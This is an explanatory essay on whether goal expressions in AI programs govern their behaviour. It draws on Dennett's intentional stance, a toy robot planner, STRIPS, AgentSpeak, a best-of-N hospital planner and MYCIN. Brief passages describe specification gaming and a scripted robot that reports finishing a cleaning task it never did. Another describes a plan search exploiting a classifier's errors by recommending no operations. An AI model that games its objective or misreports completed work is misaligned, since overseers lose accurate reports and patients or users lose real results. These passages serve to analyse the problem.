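# Are the goals written in an AI program its real goals?

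## What are a written goal and the intentional stance?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) programs contain a description of the outcome their makers want. In older programs it is usually a logical formula. Other programs contain a function that scores outcomes, and a system built on a language model may contain an ordinary English sentence. A *goal expression* is any such text or data that states an outcome and is labeled a goal, or that someone put there to serve as one. People often call it the system's goal.

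People also talk about a program's goals when they haven't seen any written in it, as when a chess player says the computer is after her queen. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the *intentional stance*: treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what such an agent would do. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how the written goal relates to the goal used in the prediction. This matters in practice because someone who finds a goal expression in a program's memory would like to know whether it governs what the program does, given that the behaviour also depends on the rest of the code, the hardware and the programmer. A very small program is enough to illustrate the question.

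### A robot in a row of five cells

A robot stands in cell 3 of a row of five cells, which run from 1 on the left to 5 on the right. It has two actions, LEFT and RIGHT. Each moves it by one cell, except that a move into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. Its memory and its program look like this:

```
MEMORY
  (AT ROBOT 3)
  (GOAL (AT ROBOT 5))

PROGRAM
  1. Read the position sensor and update (AT ROBOT ...).
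  2. Go through all sequences of LEFT and RIGHT, shortest first,
     up to a length of 4. Work out where each would take the robot.
     At the first one that makes the goal expression true,
     run that sequence and return to step 1.
  3. If no sequence makes it true, move LEFT and return to step 1.
```

Step 2 is a *planner*, the part of a system that turns a goal and a world model into actions. *Forward Planning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines a planner by its inputs, which are a description of the initial state of the world, a specification of the available actions and a description of the goal. The planner outputs a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal.

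The *world model* is the system's internal description of its surroundings and of what its actions do. Here it consists of the line (AT ROBOT 3) and the rules for LEFT and RIGHT. Realistic world models also need to state when an action is possible, so *Planning with Certainty*, a chapter in the second edition of the same textbook, gives every action a precondition as well as an effect. For example, a robot must be near an object to pick it up. The robot in the row can always attempt either move, so its rules state only effects.

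In one run, the sensor reports cell 3. The planner first tests the empty sequence, which would leave the robot in cell 3, where the goal expression is false. It then tests LEFT, which leads to cell 2, and RIGHT, which leads to cell 4, and both fail. Among the sequences of two moves, LEFT-LEFT leads to cell 1, and LEFT-RIGHT and RIGHT-LEFT lead back to cell 3. RIGHT-RIGHT leads to cell 5, where (AT ROBOT 5) is true. The planner stops after testing seven of the 31 sequences that the depth limit allows, and the motors move the robot two cells to the right. Back at step 1, the sensor reports cell 5, the empty sequence now passes the test, and the robot stays put. Step 3 is never used, because every cell in the row is within four moves of cell 5 and the planner always finds a sequence that passes.

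The robot is invented, but its design is standard. In *Computational Intelligence*, Poole, Mackworth and Goebel (1999) give a planner a query written as a logical formula, which is true when the robot is carrying a certain key and is at location o103. The planner returns a plan of four actions, in which the robot moves from o109 to o103, goes on to the mail location, picks up the key there and comes back to o103. The robot doesn't stop the first time it reaches o103, because it doesn't have the key yet and so the formula is not yet true.

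A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. As long as nobody interferes with the robot, its policy is to move RIGHT in cells 1 to 4 and do nothing in cell 5. This rule follows from the planner, the world model and the goal expression together, and the programmer did not write it down. In other systems, a programmer writes the policy directly, or a training process produces it.

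### Three ways to predict the run

Dennett's standard case is a chess-playing computer whose opponent wants to know its next move. He describes three strategies the opponent can use, and all three also apply to the robot.

Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts what an object will do by applying the laws of nature to its physical state. For the chess computer, this would mean tracing the energy of the keystrokes through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle but called it a "pointless and herculean labor". For the robot, an observer would need to know the charge of the battery, the electrical state of the memory, the friction between wheels and floor, and much else. The prediction would cover everything, including the warmth of the motors and the exact spot in cell 5 where the wheels stop, but it would include no program or goal.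 In most cases, the physical stance takes too much work to be practical. People do use it for breakdowns, because malfunctions can be predicted only from this stance and a single fact is often enough. For example, if a wire to the motor has come loose, the robot will not move.

The *design stance* ignores most of that detail. The observer predicts what a system will do by assuming that it has a certain design and that each part will do its job. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. With the robot, the observer reads the program and goes through the seven sequences by hand, which takes about a minute and yields RIGHT, RIGHT. An engineer could take the same stance at several levels of detail, following the search as above, the machine instructions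 it translates into, or the switching of the transistors, so long as she assumes that each element works as intended. If an element does not, the prediction fails. For example, nobody can predict from an alarm clock's design how it will behave when it is full of liquid helium.

One can take the *intentional stance* without knowing the code. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) define intentionality as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. "Intentional" in this sense does not mean "on purpose". To take the stance, according to Dennett, one treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to desire given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. Applied to the robot, this gives a belief that it is in cell 3 and a desire to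 be in cell 5. A rational agent with that belief and desire would take the shortest way, two moves to the right. This is the same prediction as before, and it took a few seconds to work out.

Design-stance predictions assume that the system works as its designer intended. The intentional stance saves work by also assuming that the design is good, so that the system does what it would be rational to do. Suppose someone picks up the robot after its first move, when it is in cell 4, and sets it down in cell 5. An agent that wanted to be in cell 5 would now stay there. But the program reads the sensor only in step 1 and still has one RIGHT left to run, so the robot drives into the wall, as anyone who has read the code could predict.

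An observer who relies on the intentional stance can correct the prediction afterwards by supposing that the robot had not noticed where it was. Dennett observes that when people's predictions about one another fail, they first revise what they took the person to know or want, and only later doubt that the person is rational. If too many corrections are needed, prediction becomes cumbersome, and the observer stops assuming rationality and falls back on the design stance.

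People take this risk with a chess computer because they have little choice. By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict by following the code. An opponent's best hope of predicting the machine's move was to work out the best move, given the rules and goals of chess and the information available to the machine. This may fail because the program has weaknesses, because the position has no single best move, or because the opponent is worse than the machine at finding it. The intentional stance still narrows the possibilities, since Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit.

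People who play against stronger machines are still in much the same position. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) makes this point about Lee Se-dol, the Go champion who played against the program AlphaGo. Lee could not base his predictions on how the program worked, so he could only ask what a rational opponent trying to win would do. Nothing in AlphaGo's structure corresponded to beliefs or desires, but in Bridewell's view that made no difference to how Lee had to predict its moves.

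The five-cell robot is at the other extreme. Its program is short enough to trace by hand, so the intentional stance does little more than save time for someone who can read the code. Dennett likewise accepts that an engineer can understand a thermostat without talking about beliefs. He also admits that one can make the stance fit anything. For example, we can suppose that a lectern wants to stay where it is and predict that it will, but we learn nothing from this because we already knew it would not move.

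The intentional stance is most useful when many different movements serve one goal. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. He doubts that a physiological description would reveal anything common to all these movements but absent from the animal's other movements. Saying that the animal is looking for food identifies what they have in common. The robot has only one route to cell 5, so there is little to unify.

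The three stances do not exclude one another. For Dennett, the choice between them is practical and depends on what a person is doing with the machine. An opponent takes the intentional stance, someone who wants to redesign the program takes the design stance, and a repairman takes the physical stance.

### What "its goal is cell 5" can mean

Anyone who watched the run would probably agree with the sentence "The robot's goal is cell 5." It can mean at least three things, and a different kind of evidence supports each meaning.

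The claim that a program has a certain goal can be a statement about the text in its memory. We can check it by opening the memory and finding (GOAL (AT ROBOT 5)). This line is an *explicit representation*, a distinct item in the system that stands for a content and that we can find, read and change by itself. It is also an *operative goal expression*, because the program not only stores it but reads it when choosing actions, so editing it redirects the behaviour accordingly. Dennett draws a similar distinction for information. A man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English may in some sense possess the information in it, but he cannot use it. The information that a chess computer uses to choose a move has to be available to it in a stronger sense.

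Labelling an expression GOAL therefore assumes that the rest of the program can use it as a goal. Dennett says that a theorist who calls some part of a system a message or a command takes out a "loan of intelligence", because a command needs something that can understand it. The theorist then has to explain how that something works. For the robot, there is little to explain, because a loop reads the goal expression, generates sequences and compares two cell numbers, and none of these steps leaves any understanding to account for.

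The sentence can also state an *ascribed goal*, a goal that an observer attributes to a system because the goal predicts the system's behaviour. The evidence for an ascribed goal is a record of successful predictions. Someone who has never seen the code can watch the robot start from various cells, suppose that it is heading for cell 5, and correctly predict its moves each time. In Dennett's account, the ascription can be correct even if nothing inside the system explicitly represents the goal.

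The sentence can also report what the programmer wanted. She wanted a robot that goes to cell 5, and she wrote the program for that reason. We could find this out by asking her or reading her notes. If she said she wanted something else, neither the robot's memory nor its movements would settle the matter.

Engineers who build learning systems draw a closely related distinction. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) illustrates it with a robot that has to move a mug. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to arrive in time and nothing to get broken. The *design specification* is what the designer puts into the system, such as a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The *revealed specification* is what the robot is then observed to do.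 These terms do not exactly match the ones used for the five-cell robot. An ascribed goal is an observer's summary of behaviour, while the revealed specification is the behaviour itself. And the mug robot's formula guides a learning process, whereas the five-cell robot's planner uses (AT ROBOT 5) on every run.

In the run from cell 3, the cell written in the robot's memory, the best prediction of where it will stop and the cell the programmer wants it to reach are all cell 5, so nobody has to say which of them "its goal" refers to. If the programmer had typed 4 instead of 5 by mistake, the written goal and any sensible prediction would be cell 4, and the robot would stop there, but she would still want it in cell 5. Learning systems produce subtler cases of this kind, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call specification gaming. In these cases, the behaviour satisfies the literal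 wording of an objective but misses the outcome its author intended.

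## When does a goal expression steer a program, and when is it only a label?

The five-cell robot's planner uses the goal expression only to check whether each sequence of moves would leave the robot in a cell that satisfies the goal. In some other programs, the goal expression also influences what the program tries next. In others, it does little more than start a routine, which then runs the same way whether or not it brings about the stated outcome.

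### Goals that direct a search

*Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes the General Problem Solver (GPS), an early program steered by its goal expression. The user describes the present state, the desired state and the available actions, called operators. The user also supplies a table of which operators reduce which differences between states. GPS compares the two states, picks a difference and looks up an operator that reduces it. If something prevents GPS from applying that operator, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal, which GPS handles the same way.

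Suppose a robot is in cell 4 of the row, its goal is to be in cell 5, and a closed door is between them. GPS finds that the robot is too far to the left. The table lists RIGHT for this difference, but RIGHT requires an open door, so GPS sets the subgoal of opening the door and finds the operator OPEN, which it can apply at once. It then applies RIGHT, compares the states again, finds no difference, and stops. If the user had written cell 2 as the goal, the robot would have been too far to the right, and GPS would have chosen LEFT without setting the subgoal of opening the door.

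Fikes and Nilsson (1971) used the same strategy in STRIPS, a program for planning a robot's actions at the Stanford Research Institute. A world model in STRIPS is a set of logical formulas. ATR(a) means the robot is at location a, and AT(B, b) means box B is at location b. The goal is a formula too, so "Get boxes B and C to location a" becomes AT(B, a) ∧ AT(C, a), where ∧ means "and".

To find out whether a goal holds, STRIPS calls a theorem prover, a program that tries to derive one formula from others by rules of logic. If the prover fails, STRIPS treats the unfinished proof as the difference between state and goal. It then looks for an operator whose effects would allow the proof to continue. Fikes and Nilsson illustrate this with a robot at location a and the goal ATR(b):

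1. The prover cannot derive ATR(b) from the initial world model.
2. STRIPS finds that the operator goto(m, b), which takes the robot from some location m to b, would allow the proof to continue.
3. The precondition of this operator, ATR(m), becomes a subgoal. The prover can derive it by taking m to be a.
4. STRIPS applies goto(a, b) to the world model, which removes ATR(a) and adds ATR(b).
5. The prover now derives the goal, and the plan is goto(a, b).

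The goal formula therefore affects the unfinished proof and the choice of operator as well as the final test. It also affects the order of the search, because STRIPS chooses which partial plan to work on next partly by the number of goals remaining and the types of statement in them. But the five-cell robot tries its sequences in the same order whatever its goal is, with LEFT before RIGHT even when the stated cell is on the right.

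STRIPS plans before the robot moves. Fikes and Nilsson distinguish an operator, which changes the world model, from the action routine that drives the motors. STRIPS tests its goal only against modelled states, so if the model omits a box blocking the robot's way, the prover can derive the goal from a state the robot will never reach.

The text in memory can also be misleading. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note written before the program was finished, describes how the prover tests a goal. The prover adds the goal's negation to the world model and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the goal holds. So while STRIPS is planning to bring the robot to b, its memory contains a formula meaning that the robot is *not* at b. Someone who found this formula and knew nothing about the prover could easily conclude that the program was keeping the robot away from b.

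### Goals that start a routine

A robot in a changing environment may not have time to plan, so many systems choose from a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents usually work this way. They store beliefs about the world, and their intentions are the plans they are currently carrying out. In 1996, Anand Rao introduced AgentSpeak, a language for programming such agents.

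Here is a small AgentSpeak program for a household robot:

```
+!tidy_house  : true <- !clean(room); report(finished).
+!clean(room) : true <- go(room); go(dock).
```

An exclamation mark indicates an *achievement goal*, and "+!" stands for the event of acquiring one. Each line is a plan that begins with the event that triggers it, followed by a condition on the agent's beliefs, here "true". The steps come after the arrow.

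When the robot acquires the goal tidy_house, the interpreter, which is the program that runs AgentSpeak code, finds and starts the first plan. Its first step is the goal clean(room), which triggers the second plan. The robot drives to the room and back to its dock. The second plan has no more steps, so the interpreter removes it and returns to the first, and the robot reports that it has finished, although it has cleaned nothing. The interpreter never checks whether the room is clean, or even whether the robot believes it is.

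AgentSpeak is designed to work this way. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge (2006), in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, point out that its interpreter does not require an achievement goal to describe a state that will hold when the plan ends. They consider this useful because programmers sometimes want a plan to serve simply as a procedure. The expression clean(room) then works much like the name of a subroutine. Formally verifying that a BDI agent completes every plan therefore does not prove that it achieves its goals.

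Editing the expression can give a false impression here. Suppose the programmer had written the second plan for any place X:

```
+!clean(X) : true <- go(X); go(dock).
```

If someone now changes !clean(room) to !clean(kitchen), the robot drives to the kitchen instead of the room. The edit changes only the destination. The word "clean" still selects a plan that includes no cleaning, so an observer who sees the robot change course might overestimate how much the goal expression governs its behaviour.

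### Adding a test for success

Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues (2002), in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, distinguish a goal's *declarative* aspect, a description of the desired state, from its *procedural* aspect, a set of plans for reaching it. They observe that agent platforms had adopted the procedural view to avoid lengthy deliberation, but argue that a program without a description of the desired state cannot check whether it has achieved a goal, whether the goal has become impossible, or whether two goals interfere. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues (2002), in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, similarly complain that programming frameworks had concentrated on "goals-to-do" rather than the end the agent is meant to reach.

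Winikoff and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hungry cat. The cat knows there is food on the table and plans to jump onto a chair and from there onto the table. If someone moves the food, the cat can carry out every step of its plan and arrive at an empty table. The plan has then succeeded without achieving the goal of reaching food. The cat may also come across food on a shelf on its way to the table, in which case it should abandon the rest of the plan and eat.

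To get this behaviour from a program, they propose the construct Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*), which means "achieve condition *s* using the set of plans *P*, and fail if *f* becomes true". The program runs it as follows:

- If *s* or *f* already holds according to the agent's beliefs, it does nothing.
- Otherwise it executes a plan from *P* and stops as soon as *s* or *f* becomes true.
- If the plan ends and neither is true, it tries again.

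For the cat, *s* is being where there is food, *P* contains plans for finding a way to the food, and *f* is there being no food anywhere. The goal succeeds only when *s* holds, no matter how many plans have finished.

Explicit conditions also let a program compare goals before it adopts them. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of someone who has to catch a plane at four o'clock and is considering a meeting at the university at half past three. The goals conflict because the person couldn't attend the meeting and reach the airport in time, but they wouldn't conflict if the meeting were at the airport. An agent that knows only which routines to run can't directly recognise whether its goals conflict.

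Hübner and colleagues obtain similar behaviour without changing AgentSpeak. In their simplest pattern, the programmer adds a *test goal*, written with a question mark, to the end of the plan:

```
+!clean(room) : true <- go(room); go(dock); ?clean(room).
```

The last step checks whether clean(room) is among the robot's beliefs. It isn't, so the plan fails and the robot no longer reports that it has finished. The full pattern also includes a plan that does nothing if the robot already believes the room is clean, and another that ends the work early if the robot comes to believe this while working.

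The robot is still no better at cleaning. If the programmer adds an instruction to retry after each failure, the robot may drive to the room and back forever. Hübner and colleagues warn about such loops, in which the interpreter keeps selecting a plan that cannot work. The test also checks only what the robot believes about the room, so if a faulty dirt sensor causes the robot to believe that the room is clean, the goal counts as achieved.

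Even when a program tests a goal expression at the end, the expression may not describe a state the agent is supposed to reach. Hübner and colleagues program a museum robot with the goal "patrol", which makes it wander at night. The robot never acquires a belief called "patrol", so the test fails each time and the wandering resumes. At dawn, when the robot stops believing that it is night, the interpreter ends the goal and counts it as achieved. Hübner and colleagues chose this design because patrolling has no final state. Any other word that never appears among the robot's beliefs would work just as well.

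In Winikoff and colleagues' construct, *s* determines when the agent stops and when it tries again, but *P* determines what it does in between. Suppose someone changes the cat's *s* from "at food" to "at water" but doesn't change its plans. The cat will keep going to where the food is, and it will stop only if it happens to find water. The edit would send it to water only if something worked out new plans from the new condition, as STRIPS does. Winikoff and colleagues list deriving plans from *s* as future work, for cases where the given plans fail. In *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, Sardina and Padgham (2007) later described a language with separate types of goal for triggering plans, persisting until a condition holds, and planning ahead.

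### Explanations from stored goals

A program that records its goals can also use them to explain its actions. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written around 1970, conversed in typed English about blocks on a simulated table and moved them with a simulated arm. To put one block on another, it might first have to clear the top of the lower block, which might require picking up a pyramid. SHRDLU stored each action together with the goal it served.

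When a user asked why it had picked up the pyramid, SHRDLU looked up this goal and replied, in effect, that it had done so to clear off the block. If the user asked why again, SHRDLU gave the goal one level up, which was to stack the blocks. Once the questions got back to the user's own command, SHRDLU answered that the user had asked for it.

These answers came from a record of which goal had led to which action, and that record is good evidence about how the program worked. But the household robot could keep the same kind of record. If asked why it drove to the room, it would answer "to clean the room". This would be accurate in that the goal clean(room) triggered the plan, but it would still mislead a listener, because nothing in the plan contributes to cleaning. SHRDLU's answers were informative because its routine for clearing a block actually cleared it.

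### McDermott's renaming test

English words in a program make it easy to overlook this difference. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised fellow AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and then trying to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. Ireson-Paine, in a summary also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, notes that McDermott admitted to the mistakes he ridiculed.

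*Truly Part of You*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes one of McDermott's examples. A program represents the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the line becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". Yudkowsky suggests replacing all the names, which gives G1071(G1072, G1073). Nobody could then tell whether the line was about happiness or hamburgers, because its meaning came entirely from the English words.

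The five-cell robot does better. Suppose we rename everything consistently, so that its goal line becomes:

```
(G0034 (G0035 G0036 5))
```

A patient reader can still work out what this line does. Step 1 of the program copies the position sensor's reading into another line that begins with G0035, so G0035 has to do with where the robot is. Step 2 works out the results of possible moves and runs the first sequence whose result matches the expression after G0034, so G0034 marks the place the robot will head for, as the word GOAL was meant to convey.

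If we do the same to the household robot and replace clean(room) with G0041, the reader can discover that G0041 sends the robot to a room and back, but will find nothing in the program that connects it to cleaning.

The renaming removes a source of false confidence without changing how either program behaves. The reader then has to look at what the rest of the code does with each symbol. That check may show that a name such as GOAL is accurate, as it is for the five-cell robot.

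### What the rest of the program does with it

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, makes a similar point about an algorithm with a variable that supposedly holds its preferences. He argues that the way the algorithm uses the variable makes it a preference, and that its name and content alone do not.

The five-cell robot's memory contains two expressions of the same form, (AT ROBOT 3) and (AT ROBOT 5). We can call the first a belief and the second part of a goal because the program updates the first to match the robot's position and chooses movements that will make the second true. If we changed step 1 to write the sensor reading into both lines, the goal expression would always name the robot's current cell, the empty sequence would always pass the test, and the robot would never move. The line would still be labeled GOAL, but it would be a second record of the robot's position.

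One way to find out how a program uses an expression is to change the expression and see what happens. Changing one part of a system while holding the rest fixed is called an *intervention*. Some philosophers also define causation in terms of interventions, but we use them here only as a test.

If we change the 5 in the goal expression to a 1 when the robot is in cell 3, the planner tests the empty sequence, then LEFT, then RIGHT, then LEFT-LEFT, which leads to cell 1 and passes. The robot moves two cells left and stops. We could set the goal to any other cell in the row with the same result, since the robot can reach each of them within four moves.

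The timing of the edit can matter. If we make the change after the robot has moved from cell 3 to cell 4, the robot will still continue to cell 5, because the program finishes a sequence before it plans again. The program then reads the new line, and the robot drives four cells back to cell 1. If the program instead copied the goal expression at startup and used only that copy, the edit would have no effect until someone restarted the program.

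Now consider a version in which the programmer, perhaps while looking for a bug, wrote the target directly into the planner:

```
  2. Go through all sequences of LEFT and RIGHT, shortest first,
     up to a length of 4. Work out where each would take the robot.
     At the first one that leaves it in cell 5,
     run that sequence and return to step 1.
```

The line (GOAL (AT ROBOT 5)) is still in memory, but the program never reads it. If nobody edits anything, this robot behaves like the original and tests the same seven sequences. If we change the line to cell 1, the robot still goes to cell 5. To redirect it, we have to change the constant in step 2. That constant isn't labeled as a goal, but the programmer put it there to state where the robot should end up, so it is also a goal expression, and it is the one that steers this robot.

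In another version, the planner reads the goal line but looks for the first sequence that makes it *false*. Starting in cell 3, the robot stays where it is, because (AT ROBOT 5) is already false there. If we place it in cell 5, the empty sequence fails the test, LEFT passes, and the robot moves to cell 4 and stops. It avoids the cell written in its goal line. The following table gives the cell in which each version comes to rest:

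| Version of the robot | Start in 3, line contains 5 | Start in 3, line contains 1 | Start in 5, line contains 5 | Start in 5, line contains 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Constant in the planner | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Negated test | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If we start the last version only in cell 3 and change the line from 5 to 1, it stays in cell 3 both times, and we might wrongly conclude that it ignores the line. When we start it in cell 5, the same edit changes what it does. An edit that makes no difference in one situation therefore does not show that a program never uses the expression.

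The negated version also shows that editing an expression can change a program's behaviour even when the expression isn't its goal. This robot reads its goal line whenever it plans, and the line has a regular effect on where it goes, but (AT ROBOT 5) is not its goal. STRIPS also negates its goal, but it counts a contradiction as success, so the two reversals cancel out and the robot heads for the state in the original formula. Which way an expression steers a program depends on both the text and the test that the program applies to it.

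### When a goal expression is operative

For a goal expression to be operative, the part of the program that chooses actions has to read it, or a copy that changes when it does, in time to affect the choice. Editing only the expression also has to change the program's behaviour in at least some situations, so that it selects actions that its world model predicts will bring about the newly stated outcome. This test applies only to outcomes that the program has some way of bringing about. A robot that cannot climb stairs may have an operative goal expression even though writing "upstairs" in it would achieve nothing.

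An expression can partly meet these conditions. In the household robot's clean(X), the place X affects what the robot does, but the word "clean" does not. The cat's *s* controls when it stops looking, but its plans determine where it looks. In such cases, saying which features of the behaviour depend on the text is more informative than saying only that the program has or lacks the goal written in it.

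## How much of the behaviour is fixed by the rest of the program?

The five-cell robot can reach any cell written in its goal line because its planner tries sequences of up to four moves. Suppose the programmer cuts the limit to one move to make decisions quicker, and changes nothing else. The goal line still contains (AT ROBOT 5), and the planner still reads it.

### Looking one move ahead

When the robot starts in cell 3, the planner can now test only three sequences. The empty one leaves the robot in cell 3, LEFT takes it to cell 2 and RIGHT takes it to cell 4, so all three fail. The program then falls back on step 3, which the original robot never used, and moves the robot LEFT. The search fails again in cell 2, so the robot goes on to cell 1 and then keeps driving into the wall.

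An observer who saw only these movements would probably conclude that the robot's goal was cell 1, at the opposite end of the row from the written goal. If she then put the robot in cell 4, RIGHT would pass the test, and the robot would move to cell 5 and stay there.

The goal line is still operative, because most edits to it still redirect the robot. The following table gives the cell in which the robot ends up when it starts in cell 3, for different search limits and different default moves in step 3:

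| Search limit | Default move | Line contains 1 | Line contains 2 | Line contains 3 | Line contains 4 | Line contains 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | LEFT | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | LEFT | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | RIGHT | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | none | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

When the limit is 1, the default is LEFT and the line contains 1, the robot reaches cell 1 in two moves, but the planner finds only the second. The first is the default move, which happens to be in the right direction. If the default is RIGHT and the line contains 5, the robot with the short search goes to cell 5 from every cell in the row, moving exactly as the original robot does. An observer could tell the two robots apart only by editing the line or reading the code.

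How much of the behaviour comes from the goal line therefore depends on the limit. With a limit of four, the planner always finds a sequence that passes, so changing the default has no effect. With a limit of one, the default determines which way the robot goes whenever the written cell is more than one move away.

The order of the search can matter too, if more than one outcome satisfies the goal. Suppose the goal line is (OR (AT ROBOT 2) (AT ROBOT 4)), which is true when the robot is in either cell. The planner tries LEFT before RIGHT and stops at the first success, so from cell 3 the robot always goes to cell 2. The goal expression contains no preference for cell 2 over cell 4, though an observer might report that the robot has one. If the planner tried RIGHT first, the robot would always go to cell 4.

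### A hospital planner with a hundred proposals

The robot's planner generates every sequence up to its limit. A system that gets its options from a language model works differently, because the model produces some options far more often than others. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope describe an imaginary hospital system of this kind, as part of a wider argument that talk of an AI's goals only summarises its behaviour. To plan an operation, the system goes through three steps:

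1. It asks a language model for N different plans.
2. It runs each plan through a classifier, which makers trained to estimate the odds that a plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit.
3. It picks the plan with the lowest score.

Belrose and Pope argue that "its goal is to avoid lawsuits" may be a poor description of what the system does, because the result depends on which plans the language model tends to write as well as on the classifier. Someone reading the code would probably describe the goal that way, since the classifier is the only part that compares plans.

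We can work out how much it depends on them. Let *p* be the probability that the model produces a certain kind of plan when asked once. If the requests are independent, the probability that this kind of plan appears at least once among N proposals is

1 − (1 − *p*)^N

Picking the best of N proposals can make a plan at most N times as likely as it was before, because the system can only pick plans that the model has proposed. For N = 100, a kind of plan with a probability of 1% appears at least once among the proposals 63% of the time, and a kind with a probability of one in a million appears about 0.01% of the time. Even if the classifier gave the one-in-a-million plan the best score, the hospital would see it in only about one operation in 10,000.

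A common measure of how far the selection moves the whole distribution of plans is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, we divide each plan's probability of being the final choice by its probability of being the model's answer to a single request. We then take the logarithm of this ratio and average it over the plans the system ends up choosing. If the selection changes nothing, the result is zero. For the best of N proposals, it is at most

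log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 100, this gives 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The system is about 37 times as likely to choose a plan with a log ratio of 3.6 as the model is to give that plan in answer to one request.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which several earlier papers had treated as the exact value, is only an upper bound. They give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With ten samples, the selection returns the better output 99.9% of the time, so further samples change almost nothing. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

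Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula is accurate when the model rarely produces the same output twice. If no single plan has a probability above one in a million, the formula for N = 100 is too high by at most 0.02 nats. Reasonably long operation plans would seldom repeat word for word, so 3.6 nats is probably close to the true figure for the hospital.

The bound is the same for every classifier. If the hospital replaced its classifier with a function that counts commas, picking the plan with the fewest commas would also move the distribution by at most 3.6 nats, though in a different direction. The bound rises slowly with the number of proposals, so using a million instead of 100 would raise it only to about 12.8 nats.

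### Is the classifier's score the system's goal?

Belrose and Pope conclude that the classifier is more like a piece of evidence in Bayesian reasoning than the system's true goal, because it shifts an existing distribution without replacing it. The arithmetic supports this conclusion for rare plans. The classifier's score is also unrelated to whether a plan would cure anyone, so if the chosen plans treat the patient at all, that is mostly because the language model writes plans that do.

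However, a shift of 3.6 nats can reverse a decision. Suppose 2% of the model's plans advise against operating, and the classifier always gives these plans the lowest scores. At least one of them will appear among 100 proposals 87% of the time. The language model alone would recommend surgery for 98 patients out of 100, but the whole system would advise against it for about 87. With a classifier that favoured surgery, the system would recommend it almost every time. On whether to operate, the scoring function therefore meets the conditions for an operative goal expression.

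One reply to Belrose and Pope is that a stronger search would give the classifier more control. With a million proposals, the one-in-a-million plan has a 63% chance of appearing. Other search methods can find it with far fewer proposals. Suppose the plan with the lowest score combines six unusual features, each of which the model includes one time in ten, independently of the others. If the system samples complete plans, it needs a million on average to get one with all six features. But if each feature lowers the score by itself, the system can keep the best plan so far and have the model rewrite one part at a time. It then needs about ten attempts for each feature, or sixty in all. With the same model and classifier, the system now regularly finds a plan that it would otherwise almost never find.

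A broader generator can help as well, because no amount of sampling will produce a plan that the model never writes. But it helps little if the search is weak. If the generator produced random strings of letters, it would favour no plan over another, but the best of 100 strings would still be gibberish.

Belrose and Pope did consider very large values of N, where they expect the system to find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They see this as further evidence that the system does not pursue the inner objective. Whether it is depends on which objective we mean. The classifier computes a number from the text of a plan, and its makers hope that this number tracks the risk of a lawsuit. A hospital that only cleans might well be sued by the patients it leaves untreated, but its plan would still have a very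 low score. So the example is evidence against the claim that the system's goal is to avoid lawsuits, but not against the claim that it minimises the score, which it does more thoroughly with a very large N than with 100 proposals.

They also doubt that more search would lead this system to propose blackmail or hacking, since there is no reason to expect a classifier trained on past operation plans to give such plans extreme scores. This is plausible, but it depends on what this classifier rewards. With a different scoring function, the same search could produce very different plans.

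### MYCIN and the order of clauses

The rest of a program can also contain a method that its makers chose carefully but never wrote down as a goal or a rule. The best-documented case is MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend drugs. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes its main strategy as *backward chaining*. MYCIN starts from a goal, such as finding out which organism is causing an infection, and looks for rules that could settle it. The conditions of those rules become new goals, and the process repeats until MYCIN reaches facts it can ask the user about.

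MYCIN could explain its questions in terms of these goals. In one consultation, it displayed a question about whether the patient was a compromised host, meaning someone with weak defences against infection. When the user typed WHY, MYCIN displayed the explanation that the answer would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. A second WHY produced the next goal up, determining whether the patient had received corticosteroids, and a third produced the goal of identifying the organisms. As with SHRDLU, these answers came from the goals and rules the program was actually using.

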